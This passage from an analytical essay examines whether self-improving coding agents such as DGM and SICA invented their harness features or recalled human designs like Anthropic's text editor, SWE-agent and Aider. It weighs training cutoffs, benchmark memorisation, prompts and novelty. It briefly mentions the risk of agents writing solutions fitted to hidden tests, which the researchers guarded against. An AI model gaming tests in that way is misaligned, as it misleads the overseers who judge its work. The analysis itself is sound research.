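The same test gives an even clearer result for the seed, which people wrote. No task could have led two programmers independently to all the phrases that the tool description in DGM's seed shares with Anthropic's description of its editor. Both descriptions begin with "custom editing tool for viewing, creating and editing files", apart from one comma. In both, `view` lists the contents of a directory "up to 2 levels deep", `create` does not work on an existing file, and "response clipped" marks output that the tool has shortened.

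The rest of the seed has a similar origin. In an article on its SWE-bench results, Anthropic describes a deliberately minimal harness for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt, a Bash Tool for running commands and an Edit Tool. DGM's seed has the same two tools. Anthropic says its Bash Tool description covers escaping inputs, the lack of internet access and how to run commands in the background. The seed's description covers all three.

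The builders of the seed had therefore evidently adapted Anthropic's harness and removed parts of its editor. Zhang and colleagues explain that they kept the seed simple so that improvements would be easy to see. As a result, much of what DGM added to the editor was already in Anthropic's version. The seed's description ends with a note that the tool doesn't support partial edits or partial viewing, which is close to a statement of the first improvement to make.

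Anthropic's engineers built their harness on an earlier human-designed one, the SWE-agent framework. They tried several ways of specifying an edit before settling on string replacement, which proved the most reliable. Their design required the old text to occur exactly once. DGM's best agents therefore ended up with an editing method that people had already found through trial and feedback while working with the same model.

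The seed's wording is only a partial alternative explanation for the match. A model that reads half of a familiar description is more likely to produce the other half, but only if it has already learned the missing words, and the seed's description contains none of the five new names. The wording does limit how far the finding extends. If the builders had written a simple editor in their own words, Claude might have added the same functions under other names, and the case for recall would have been much harder to make.

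### What the models could have learned by their cutoffs

A model can only recall designs that were in its training data, so it matters whether the human designs predate the training cutoffs of the two models involved. OpenAI's documentation page *o1* lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023 for the model that proposed DGM's changes. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doesn't distinguish the October version, which wrote DGM's code, from the original.

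| Human design | Public since | Before o1's cutoff? | Before Claude's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (memory of past attempts) | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Aider (diffs, repository map, test runs) | 2023, in early versions | In part | Yes |
| SWE-agent (line-range editor, search commands) | Spring 2024 | No | Barely, if at all |
| Agentless (patch ranking) | July 2024 | No | No |
| Anthropic's text editor | October 2024 | No | No |

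The date in the entry for Aider differs from the spring 2024 date that Zhang and colleagues give. Gauthier was already publishing versions of Aider in 2023, so o1 may have learned from some of them.

A model's knowledge becomes less reliable before its training data ends. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, Anthropic distinguishes between the last date of a model's training data and an earlier date up to which its knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, these dates are July 2025 and January 2025. Few web pages discuss anything new at first, and a model learns less from a handful of pages than from thousands. If the same holds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it probably knew little or nothing about SWE-agent, even if its training data included a few early pages about it.

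The models' cutoffs are late enough for them to have recalled the general ideas behind these features. Reflexion predates both cutoffs, so either model could have recalled showing an agent its earlier attempts. They could also have learned about partial edits and running tests from early versions of Aider. Neither model could have learned about patch ranking from Agentless by its cutoff, but sampling many patches is an older idea, and a model could combine it with the ordinary practice of testing code. SICA's code locator also rests on an older idea, since programmers' editors could jump to a name's definition long before any of these harnesses existed.

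The timeline gives much less support to the claim that DGM's models recalled a particular published harness. Most of the harnesses built for SWE-bench appeared too late. Anthropic's, which matches by far the most closely in its details, appeared last, six months after Claude's stated cutoff and a year after o1's. Either the names in DGM's editor are a coincidence, or the models learned them from something other than ordinary web text.

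### How the names could have reached DGM

After training a model on a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of the work they want it to do, and a stated cutoff may be a poor guide to what this later material includes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) may well have learned about the editor in this way, since Anthropic released the two on the same day. Before the release, Anthropic had tested the tool descriptions on a wide variety of agent tasks. Anthropic also states in its documentation that the format of the editor's commands "is built into Claude's model", so developers don't have to supply it.

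Taken literally, "built in" would mean that Claude was trained on the editor, but the phrase may refer to Anthropic's service as a whole. Anthropic also charges developers for about 700 additional input tokens (the small units of text that language models process) whenever they use the editor, which suggests that its servers insert a written description of the tool into the prompt. Training on the tool is still likely, because a developer that designs an editor for its model has good reason to train the model to use it, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't prove it.

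If Claude did learn the editor in later training, reproducing it still counts as recall, but of a tool its developer trained it to use rather than one published in a paper or a public repository. A model from another company might not have reproduced the same names.

The SWE-bench run poses a further difficulty because the names didn't first appear in Claude's code. Zhang and colleagues print the proposal that o1 wrote for what seems to be agent 24, and it already asks for a `str_replace` command with `old_str` and `new_str`. It also requires `old_str` to match "consecutive lines", although a command that searches for text doesn't need complete lines. Anthropic's description of its editor includes almost the same requirement. Claude could therefore have taken the names from its instructions, so the explanation has to account for o1's knowledge instead.

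OpenAI finished o1 in December 2024, so some late training material may have mentioned Anthropic's editor. In the o1 system card, OpenAI reports that the training data included paywalled content and specialised archives as well as public text, but this doesn't show that any of it dated from after October 2023. Anthropic released the editor less than two months before OpenAI finished o1, which left little time for such material to have much effect.

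The logs are a more plausible route. o1 made its diagnosis by reading the log of a failed task, and in the SWE-bench run Claude had attempted that task. Suppose Claude saw a tool described much like Anthropic's editor and, out of habit, tried to call `str_replace` with an `old_str` and a `new_str`. The seed's editor would have returned an error, the log would have recorded the call and the error, and o1 could have proposed adding the missing command.

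This would complicate the distinction between recall and discovery. The process would look like discovery, since feedback from a failure led to a new feature, but the failure would have come from Claude's training with another editor, and the fix would have restored what Claude had learned to expect. The fix would also be a sensible improvement, because an agent works better with tools its model knows how to use.

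Zhang and colleagues have published the model outputs from their experiments, so anyone could check this by searching for `old_str` in the records that o1 read before it wrote the proposal. If the name isn't there, the remaining explanations for o1's wording would be late training or coincidence.

The Polyglot run points more directly to Claude. o3-mini attempted the tasks in that run, so the logs that o1 read showed o3-mini's habits, not Claude's. Claude still wrote the changes to the harness, and they match Anthropic's editor more completely than those in the SWE-bench run. Without the proposals from the Polyglot run, we can't be certain which names o1 suggested. But Claude had the best opportunity to learn the whole set, so Claude is the simplest explanation for names such as `undo_edit` and `insert_line`.

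Claude's training could also have influenced the result in another way. The arbitrary-details test assumes that names don't affect performance, but they may for a model trained on a particular editor. Claude might make fewer mistakes with `old_str` than with `old_token` because it has had more practice with `old_str`. Benchmark selection would then favour Anthropic's names, even if proposals used them only occasionally. This could explain part of agent 24's lead over agent 6, which used other names, although agent 6's editor had more serious faults. It can't explain the Polyglot run, where an OpenAI model used the editor during the tests.

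The evidence for recall is therefore strong for the details of one feature and much weaker for the others. In DGM's patch ranking, Claude added names such as `num_candidates` and `valid_patches` around the existing `score_tie_breaker` function. Almost any programmer would choose these names, so they are equally consistent with Claude recalling an older idea and with it working out the feature from the code it was given.

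### Memorised bug fixes and recalled designs

Models can reproduce specific material from public repositories. An audit led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human bug fix or details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI concludes that all of these models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It also found evidence that a model is more likely to solve a problem that was in its training data, because that data includes details that the hidden tests require and the problem statement omits.

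Memorisation could affect DGM's scores as well as its designs. Of the 200 tasks in its SWE-bench run, 153 come from Django, a widely used web framework, and the rest come from Sphinx and Astropy. If Claude had memorised some of the fixes, the seed agent would have benefited along with its descendants, so memory alone wouldn't explain the rise in scores. But it may have helped indirectly, because an agent that makes three attempts and tests each one has more chances to get a half-remembered fix right.

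Evidence that models memorised fixes is only weak evidence that they memorised harness designs. Django's code has been copied a huge number of times, and models memorise text far more readily when it appears often in their training data. Many of the fixes had also been public for years before OpenAI and Anthropic collected their data, while the relevant harnesses were new or didn't exist yet. The audit covered the leading models of early 2026, which are more recent than o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their training data could include more about SWE-bench.

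The two kinds of memory also require different tests. A bug fix has an exact text, so researchers can give a model the start of a problem and check whether it produces the known answer. This test doesn't work for a harness design, which can be implemented in many ways. A model might have learned the idea of a repository map from Aider and then written one that shares no lines with Gauthier's code. The absence of copied code is therefore weak evidence against recall of a harness design, and the presence of copied bug fixes is weak evidence for it.

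The audit does make one part of the recall view more credible, because it confirms that developers train their models on public repositories and that models can retain specific details from them. Harnesses are public repositories too, and by the time of the audit, SWE-agent and Agentless had been available as training data for two years. A self-improvement run with a model from 2026 would therefore leave much more room for recall than DGM's did, and a similar match with a published harness would be less surprising. Proving that a particular design was in the training data would require searching that data, which outsiders can do for a few openly documented models but not for o1 or Claude.

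## The view that the task and the set-up leave few alternatives

If nearly every workable coding agent needs a tool for editing part of a file, that tool will keep appearing across runs, regardless of how good the search is or what the model has memorized. There may be few alternatives because fixing bugs in large projects requires certain tools. The experimenters may also have limited the options through their seed agents, benchmarks and instructions. Changing the set-up should change the features that came from it, but not those the task requires.

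### Why partial edits are cheaper

Developers of language models charge by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose an agent has to change one line of a 1,000-line file, with ten tokens per line. The model must write about 10,000 tokens to overwrite the whole file, but perhaps 100 to replace the line, including the old text, the new text and a short command. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the overwrite costs 15 cents and the replacement 0.15 cents. The time shrinks by the same factor, because models write one token after another. At an assumed speed of 60 tokens per second, the overwrite takes nearly three minutes and the replacement less than two seconds. Under SICA's utility formula, these savings count as much as a gain of 28 percentage points in benchmark score.

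The text of the overwrite also stays in the conversation, which the model rereads at every later step. Rereading 10,000 tokens over 20 more steps adds 200,000 input tokens, which costs 60 cents at Anthropic's price of $3 per million, before any discount for repeated text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could take in 200,000 tokens at once, so 20 such overwrites would fill that space. It could also write at most 8,192 tokens in one response, too few for this file.

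Copying unchanged lines takes extra output and can introduce errors. If a model miscopies one line in 10,000, an overwrite that should leave 999 lines alone has a 9.5% chance of damaging at least one of them.

All this favours writing little text, but several editing methods allow that, including Aider's diffs, SWE-agent's line ranges and Anthropic's text replacement. So does `sed`, a standard Unix command that can print or change selected lines, and both seed agents could run shell commands. The description of the shell tool in DGM's seed even recommends `sed` for viewing lines 10 to 25 of a file. A special editor was therefore valuable but not essential. Yang and colleagues explain that `sed` is cumbersome for changes that span several lines and doesn't show the model the result, so mistakes go unnoticed.

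Making several attempts also suits the task. If an agent solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. The agent benefits only if it can tell which patch is right, and running tests is an easy way to find out, so patch ranking and test runners are naturally used together.

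### What the tools were worth in 2024

Yang and colleagues measured the value of such tools by changing SWE-agent's interface one part at a time. The scores below are for GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite.

| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
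| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly three points, so the smaller losses could be chance, but the 7.7-point loss without the edit command is less likely to be. Without that command, the model had to overwrite files or use tools such as `sed`, much as it would in DGM's seed.

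The case for a code locator is weaker. Without search commands, the agent could still search through the shell, and it scored only 2.3 points lower. The benefit also depended on the search tool's form. A version that showed matches one at a time, which Yang and colleagues modelled on editors for human programmers, did worse than no search tool at all. The agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context.

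These results also reflect the weaknesses of one model. In 51.7% of its attempts on the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the linter rejected. Its attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. An editor that catches such mistakes is less useful to a model that rarely makes them.

### Convergence in nature and in science

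Biologists use the term convergent evolution when separate lineages develop similar structures under similar demands. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had nothing so complex. But in a vertebrate's eye, nerve fibres pass in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a blind spot, while in an octopus's eye they run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot.

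Historians and sociologists of science call a similar pattern multiple discovery. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. They asked whether an invention becomes inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science.

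Both comparisons hold only if the origins are separate, which is hard to guarantee. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. SICA and DGM share much more, since both ran on the same Claude model, which had learned from the writing and code of human programmers. So their agreement with human designs can't count as convergence between separate lineages, and the shared names in DGM's editor suggest a common source.

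The human designs are better evidence that the task pushes designers toward certain features. Gauthier, Yang and colleagues and Anthropic's engineers all gave models a way to edit part of a file, but each chose a different method. If designs converge because of the task, we would expect them to share functions but differ in details. These designers weren't isolated from one another, however, since Anthropic built its harness on SWE-agent's framework.

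### Agents with only a shell

If the task made special tools necessary, agents without them would do badly, as they did in 2024. With only a shell, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite, or 7.3% when the prompt contained no worked example.

Newer models do far better. The SWE-bench team compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a shell. The model issues a command, reads the output and repeats this until it has finished. In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that this agent had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with 100 lines of Python. The team ran newer models in February 2026, and the ten best, from seven developers, scored between 70.0% and 76.8%, according to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Claude Opus 4.5 came first.

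The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lite and Verified contain different problems, mini-SWE-agent changed how models issue commands between its first and second versions, and newer models may have memorised some solutions. But these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 11% to over 70%. DGM's best agent, with its partial editor and patch ranking, solved 50.0% of its 200 Verified tasks. The later models scored at least 20 points higher without either feature.

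The comparison shows that strong models can do without the tools, but a richer harness might still improve their scores. Willison points out that the shell-only test uses the same prompt for every model, so it does not measure what a better harness or a tailored prompt could add. There are signs that such gains were still possible in 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade of its harness, test environments and token limits in February of that year. Epoch AI changed all three at once, so the share of the increase due to the harness is unknown.

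This benchmark in any case leaves little room for improvement. At 76.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 left 116 of the 500 problems unsolved. OpenAI's audit found about 82 problems whose tests reject correct solutions. If all 82 are among the 116, a better harness could solve at most 34 more problems, or about seven percentage points. In 2024, SWE-agent's edit command alone accounted for 7.7 points of a model's 18.0% score.

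The task therefore explains well why partial editors helped the models of 2024, but it explains less well why a stronger model would need them. If a self-improving agent with a 2026 model still built a partial editor that brought no measurable gain, habit or instructions would explain this better than need.

### Familiar features that brought little gain

In a separate run of SICA, Robeyns and colleagues replaced the coding problems with AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent added an independent checker for mathematics, a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and a procedure for systematic reasoning, all of which are familiar ideas, but its scores barely rose.

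Most of the ability was already in the model. With its reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA by itself, an average of 83%. SICA's seed agent, which used o3-mini for its reasoning sub-agent, averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to that sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions did harm by interrupting the reasoning o3-mini had learned in training.

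Here the agent kept adding plausible features that brought little benefit, so need can't explain the additions. The loop explains them at least in part, because SICA instructs its agent to find and implement an improvement at every iteration. The agent can't report that the harness is good enough, so it will propose something even when little is left to gain. The choice of a checker or a calculator must then come from the questions, the model's training or both.

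### The benchmarks behind SICA's tools

The benchmarks in SICA's coding run were more directly tied to the features. Besides SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench (a set of competitive-programming questions), Robeyns and colleagues used two tests that the agent had put together at their prompting.

In the file-editing test, the agent received a real project as it stood before a change and had to make one file match its version after the change. The test excluded trivial changes and complete overwrites, so the remaining edits were ones for which overwriting the whole file is wasteful. In the symbol-location test, the agent saw a place where a project used a name and had to give the file, line and column of the name's definition. The seed agent, which could only overwrite files and had no special tool for finding definitions, went on to build both an editor and a locator.

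The table gives the scores after each change. The last column is the average time per problem over all four benchmarks.

| Iteration | Change | File editing | Symbol location | SWE-bench Verified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seed | 82% | 35% | 17% | 130 |
| 1 | Smart Editor | 87% | 32% | 14% | 124 |
| 2 | Quicker overwriting | 92% | 31% | 17% | 151 |
| 3 | Diffs in the Smart Editor | 82% | 33% | 22% | 127 |
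| 4 | Simpler tests of the agent's code | 88% | 31% | 38% | 148 |
| 5 | Code summariser | 89% | 31% | 30% | 135 |
| 6 | Clean-up of editor input | 96% | 31% | 37% | 134 |
| 7 | Verification of edits | 92% | 35% | 33% | 135 |
| 8 | Shorter reports of edits | 93% | 33% | 27% | 129 |
| 9 | Syntax-tree locator | 88% | 40% | 47% | 126 |
| 10 | Better routing of editing tasks | 87% | 41% | 46% | 107 |
| 11 | Special handling of large files | 89% | 43% | 44% | 130 |
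| 12 | Locator combined with text search | 91% | 38% | 44% | 104 |
| 13 | Shorter context around edits | 86% | 40% | 27% | 113 |
| 14 | Faster locator | 94% | 34% | 53% | 117 |
| 15 | None listed | 91% | 40% | 51% | 115 |

The SWE-bench scores have standard errors of up to about seven points, so two neighbouring versions can easily differ by ten points by chance. Averages over several versions are more informative. The symbol score averaged 32% in iterations 1 to 8 and 39% from iteration 9, when the agent added its locator. The SWE-bench average rose from 27% to 45% over the same periods. Other changes contributed to the SWE-bench increase, but the locator seems to have helped.

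The evidence for the editor is less clear. The seed already scored 82% on file editing by overwriting files, and later versions averaged 90%. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster editing and lower cost. But the average time per problem rose from 130 seconds for the seed to 135 seconds for versions 1 to 8, and the average cost rose from $1.91 to $2.16. Time spent on editing may still have fallen, since these averages also include competitive programming and other work.

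Comparing SICA with DGM helps separate the influence of the benchmarks from that of the task. DGM had no test of symbol location or file editing. Neither of its best agents built a symbol locator, but both built partial editors. SICA's benchmarks may well explain its locator, but a special editing test wasn't necessary to produce an editor. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

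SICA's utility formula may also explain why its agent lacks patch ranking, which requires several attempts at the same problem. An agent that solves a problem for $2 in 120 seconds gets a utility of 0.85. If it makes three attempts in parallel, the cost rises to $6 and the utility falls to 0.75. Its solve rate would have to rise by 20 percentage points to make up the loss. Three attempts in a row would take 360 seconds and exceed the time limit, which halves the utility. DGM's rule for choosing parents does not include cost or time, and patch ranking appeared in both of its runs.

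### What DGM's prompt makes likely

DGM's designers influenced its features through the seed and the prompt they used to ask o1 for proposals. The seed was a version of Anthropic's harness without partial editing, and the description of its editing tool named the missing abilities. Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified with its own harness and the same Claude model, which is about what DGM's best agent scored. The tasks and limits differed, but much of DGM's improvement may have come from restoring what the seed lacked.

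The prompt, which Zhang and colleagues print in full, narrows the options further. The table lists the prompt's main parts and the proposals that each part makes more likely.

| Part of the prompt | Likely effect on proposals |
|---|---|
| A summary that divides the agent into a main function, tools and utilities | Changes to a tool or to the workflow |
| A remark that the agent easily uses common tools such as file editing, while niche tools may need extra instructions | Better versions of common tools, especially the editor |
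| A ban on endless loops | A fixed maximum number of attempts |
| The log of a failed task and the failed patch | Remedies for visible trouble, such as clumsy edits or an empty patch |
| The hidden tests and their results, with the advice that the agent should write its own tests | Test runners and checks on finished patches |
| A request for general tools that work in any repository | Standard programming tools rather than tricks for Django |
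| A request for one high-impact improvement | A self-contained feature rather than a new design for the whole agent |
| A request to modify existing tools, where possible, instead of adding new ones | A finer editor rather than a separate code locator |
| A request to write the proposal as a GitHub issue | The kind of feature request that is common in public projects |

These effects are inferences from the prompt's wording. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, so nobody has measured how strongly each part influenced o1. Some of the hints are still obvious. The prompt stated that the agent couldn't see the hidden tests and ought to write its own, which comes close to suggesting a test runner. The preference for modifying existing tools could help explain why DGM refined its editor but didn't add a locator.

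The prompt for the Polyglot run contains an even plainer hint. Zhang and colleagues use `edit_line_ranges` as their example of a parameter in a note on the correct format for tool descriptions. They may have written the note after an earlier agent made a formatting mistake with a parameter of that name, but it still showed o1 an editing tool that works on ranges of lines. The best Polyglot agent then gained a partial editor, although this editor replaced text and inserted lines instead of accepting line ranges. The run is therefore weak evidence that o1 or Claude would have thought of a partial editor unaided.

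Zhang and colleagues guarded against the most obvious misuse of the hidden tests, which is writing solutions to fit particular tests. They asked for general improvements, and they found no such solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand. But asking for general improvements also steers proposals towards well-known designs, because tools that work in any repository are the ones people are most likely to have built and published already.

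### How early ideas shape later ones

The features an agent adds early in a run can limit what it adds later. Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's early ideas often led to variations on the same theme. When the agent began with a poor idea, such as an excessive concern with caching open files, its later suggestions tended to be worse too. They therefore expect results to vary more between runs.

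In the coding run, the agent kept revising tools it had already built. After creating the Smart Editor at iteration 1, it added diffs to the editor, cleaned up its input and shortened its output. The first locator at iteration 9 led to a combined version at iteration 12 and a faster one at iteration 14. SICA's eight or more changes to file editing are therefore poor evidence of eight separate needs, since they may reflect one need and repeated revisions of the agent's first solution.

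SICA and both DGM runs built editors that could change part of a file, and SICA did so at the first opportunity. If the first idea were largely a matter of chance, path dependence should have made the runs drift apart as each developed its own theme, so something must have favoured this idea from the start. In all three runs, the seed's editor could only overwrite files and the same Claude model wrote the changes, so both the set-up and the model's recall could explain the similarity.

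### What hints don't explain

One reply is that a hint can explain why a feature appears but not why it works. Zhang and colleagues' prompt may have led o1 to ask for finer editing, but only testing could show that agent 24's editor worked far better than agent 6's.

The reply is persuasive for DGM, whose evolved editor also helped with models and tasks outside the original run. It is less persuasive for SICA, where the agent could get the idea for a feature from the same benchmarks used to score it. An agent that sees its scores on file editing has a reason to propose an editor, and any editor that improves those scores raises the agent's utility, even if it helps little elsewhere. SWE-bench is the more independent check, since nobody designed it around SICA's missing tools, and there the first version with the Smart Editor solved 14% of the tasks, compared with the seed's 17%.

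## Whether agents have built features that people had not

Every feature in the table of recurring additions had a human precedent, but self-improving agents may also have added things that nobody had built before. Whether they have depends on what counts as new, and there are three levels of novelty:

- A new mechanism works on a principle that no earlier design used for the same job.
- A new combination joins known mechanisms in a way that nobody had tried.
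- A new implementation or setting is a known design in fresh code, or a known design at work on a new kind of task.

DGM's text-replacement editor is a new implementation. DGM's best SWE-bench harness may be a new combination of parts, although Agentless had already included several of them together.

All three levels concern what is new to the world, which the philosopher Margaret Boden calls historical creativity. She distinguishes it from psychological creativity, which produces something new only to its creator. An agent can discover a design by trial and feedback years after people published it, so a design that an agent discovers isn't necessarily new to the world. If the agent recalled the design, it isn't a new mechanism, but the agent could still join recalled parts into a new combination.

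A single earlier example refutes a claim that a mechanism is new. New combinations of known parts are much easier to find, because twenty parts can form 15,504 different sets of five, and nobody has built most of them. A new combination is therefore interesting only if it does something that simpler or older combinations don't.

People who build harnesses rarely invent mechanisms either. SWE-agent's command for replacing a range of numbered lines does much the same as one in `ed`, a Unix editor from around 1970. Agentless borrowed from Aider and from older repair tools. These harnesses were new mostly in how they combined existing mechanisms and in having a language model as the user instead of a person. A lack of new mechanisms would therefore not, by itself, set agents apart from human designers.

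### The designs of 2024

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) made an early claim to novelty in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They wrote that their search could "progressively invent agents with novel designs", and that these agents outperformed the best human-designed ones. These agents are also harnesses, but they answer questions and solve puzzles instead of editing software.

The prompt calls for "interestingly new agents" but also encourages GPT-4o to take inspiration from academic papers, and it describes the model as knowing the literature on agents well. GPT-4o then reviews its proposal and replaces it if it isn't innovative compared with the designs in the archive. That check covers a few dozen designs at most, so a method that people had published elsewhere would pass it.

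Hu and colleagues print the code of several agents, and two of them make good test cases. Both come from the search on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent works as follows:

1. Four model calls, in the roles of a physics expert, a chemistry expert, a biology expert and a science generalist, each answer the question.
2. Four critics with matching roles each review the three answers from the other fields.
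3. Each expert revises its answer in the light of three reviews.
4. A final call reads the four revised answers and decides.

The new agent makes 21 calls per question. The ideas it combines were already in the archive, which included seven human designs. One was a debate between models with roles such as physics expert and chemistry expert. Another, Self-Refine, had a critic review an answer before a second attempt. The new agent's instruction for revising an answer is identical to the one in the Self-Refine code.

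It also contains an instruction that serves no purpose. In Self-Refine, the critic reports whether the answer is certainly correct, and the program stops if the critic says it is. The Peer Review critics receive almost the same instruction, but the program never uses their verdict. Since the instruction has no use there, copying best explains its presence. The source was in the prompt, so GPT-4o's training isn't needed to explain the wording.

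The complete design had a precedent too. In November 2023, Zhenran Xu and colleagues published a method based on academic peer review, in which several models solve a problem separately, review one another's solutions and then revise their own. GPT-4o probably wasn't trained on this paper, because OpenAI lists its knowledge cutoff as October 2023. The agent may well have arrived at the combination independently, but it was not the first to do so. Only its implementation was new, with its particular roles and its final decision.

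The Divide and Conquer Agent has a model split a question into smaller problems, gives these to four experts, and uses another call to merge the answers. Least-to-most prompting, published in 2022, already had a model break a problem into parts and solve them in order. Decomposed Prompting, from the same year, passed the parts to specialised handlers. Splitting a problem and giving the parts to specialists were therefore both known, as was combining the two.

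The agent's own contribution is questionable. It assigns experts to sub-problems by their order, so the first sub-problem always goes to the physics expert, even if it concerns chemistry. The experts also don't see the original question or one another's answers, so an expert whose sub-problem depends on an earlier result has to work without it.

The most original step in the printed code may be a mistake. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent writes five candidate programs, tests them on the puzzle's examples, gathers criticism from several simulated reviewers and revises. Before the revision, one step is meant to remove redundancy from the criticism, according to a comment in the code. It splits all the text into words and keeps one copy of each, in no fixed order. The model therefore has to revise its program using a shuffled list of words. If this mechanism is new, that is probably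 because people had no use for it.

The agent scored 13.7% on ARC with GPT-3.5, while the best human design in the comparison scored 8.0%, but its use of five candidates, tests and repeated revisions was familiar. Hu and colleagues trace its feedback procedure to three ideas that appeared at iterations 5, 11 and 12, so they too describe a combination of earlier ideas.

A better argument for invention comes from runs that began with an empty archive. In mathematics, the best agent from such a run scored 67.5%, compared with 39.0% for the best human design and 53.4% for an agent from a run that started with the human designs. On the other three benchmarks, agents from the empty start did slightly worse than those from the usual start, but they still beat the human designs on average. GPT-4o evidently didn't need examples to write effective agents. But it had learned about most of the published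 methods in training, so emptying the archive removed only the smaller source of known ideas.

A new arrangement may also add little. On GPQA, the best agent from that search scored 34.6% and the best human design scored 31.6%, each with a margin of error of 3.2 points.

### The difficulty of getting new ideas

A year later, Robeyns and colleagues gave a more sober account of SICA. They write that a key difficulty was getting the agent to propose changes that were truly novel, feasible and interesting, and that other researchers on open-ended learning have had the same problem.

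The remark is credible because it counts against their own system, but it is still an impression, since they don't say how many proposals they judged or by what standard. It also doesn't contradict the results of Hu and colleagues, who asked only for designs that differed from those in an archive. Such designs are easy to get from a language model, but SICA needed ones that were also worth building.

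This was harder because SICA could spend an hour on a single change, and a full iteration cost about $470 on average, presumably mostly for the benchmarks. The run had only 15 iterations, and each strange idea that failed used up one of them. With so few attempts, it makes sense to favour improvements that usually work, which tend to be familiar ones.

### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 added

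Later systems use better models, and some also make better use of old results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MGM, which builds on DGM and changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. DGM bases most edits on one failed task. MGM can also show the agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or how an agent from another branch attempted the same task.

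The second option asks the agent to work out what the other agent did better and to build that ability into its own code. This addresses a limitation of DGM, which cannot merge two branches. It also produces new combinations of existing abilities, since the useful behaviour is already elsewhere in the archive.

With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MGM's best agent raised the score on a 60-task subset of Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same seed and budget. MGM reached 74.6% without comparisons between branches, so sharing what other agents had learned seems to have helped a lot, although each result comes from a single run.

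None of these scores shows that the harness contained a feature people had not already built, however large the gain, because a seed agent that lacks a standard feature can improve enormously when it gets one. In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe the additions as reusable improvements to the agent's workflow, which is a claim about usefulness rather than novelty.

MGM made only 24 edits, compared with DGM's 80. A feature that the model proposes once in a thousand tries has about a 2% chance of appearing in 24 edits. Comparative evidence may raise that chance, but such a short search is still more likely to find good uses for common ideas than to find rare ones.

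Four other systems add different kinds of features. HyperAgents (2026) extends DGM so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure for producing new agents. Meta-Harness (2026) gives a coding agent the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and asks it for a better one. Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE, 2026) lets an agent edit a harness's tools, memory and middleware (the code that runs between a model's steps). Live-SWE-agent (2025) starts each task with little more than a shell and writes its own tools while it works.

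| System | Addition | Human precedent | Level of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents | Memory that persists between rounds of self-improvement | Reflexion's stored reflections | New setting |
| HyperAgents | Records of how each version performed | The archive-analysis tool in SICA's seed | New implementation |
| Meta-Harness | A summary of the computing environment before the first step | The directory tree and system information in SICA's seed prompt | New implementation, with more detail |
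| AHE | Middleware that checks or redirects the agent | SWE-agent's linter and SICA's overseer | New implementation |
| Live-SWE-agent | Editing and search tools | SWE-agent and Anthropic's editor | New implementation |
| Live-SWE-agent | A reader for MARC files, a format for library catalogues | Existing software libraries for MARC | New setting |

Most of these precedents are easy to find. Several were in SICA's human-written seed, and the others are among the best-known harnesses and agent methods. However, the precedents match the agents' features in general function, and a close reading of the code could still reveal implementation details that had no precedent.

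The tools that Live-SWE-agent writes for a single task are the hardest to assess, because programmers write similar throwaway scripts every day and seldom publish them, so no search for precedents could be complete. These tools are best described as known techniques in new settings, even if perhaps nobody had written a script that prints exactly the catalogue fields needed to fix a certain bug. They also differ most from the features that recur, because their details come from the project at hand and no general harness would include them.

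Writing tools during a task also has precedents. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, first released in 2023, had one model write reusable tools for another. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from the same year, stored useful programs as skills. The model in Live-SWE-agent wrote its own tools, but people came up with the idea that a coding agent should do this.

None of the additions in the table is therefore clearly a new mechanism. Some of the complete harnesses are probably new combinations, because so many are possible.

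### One novel design out of 72

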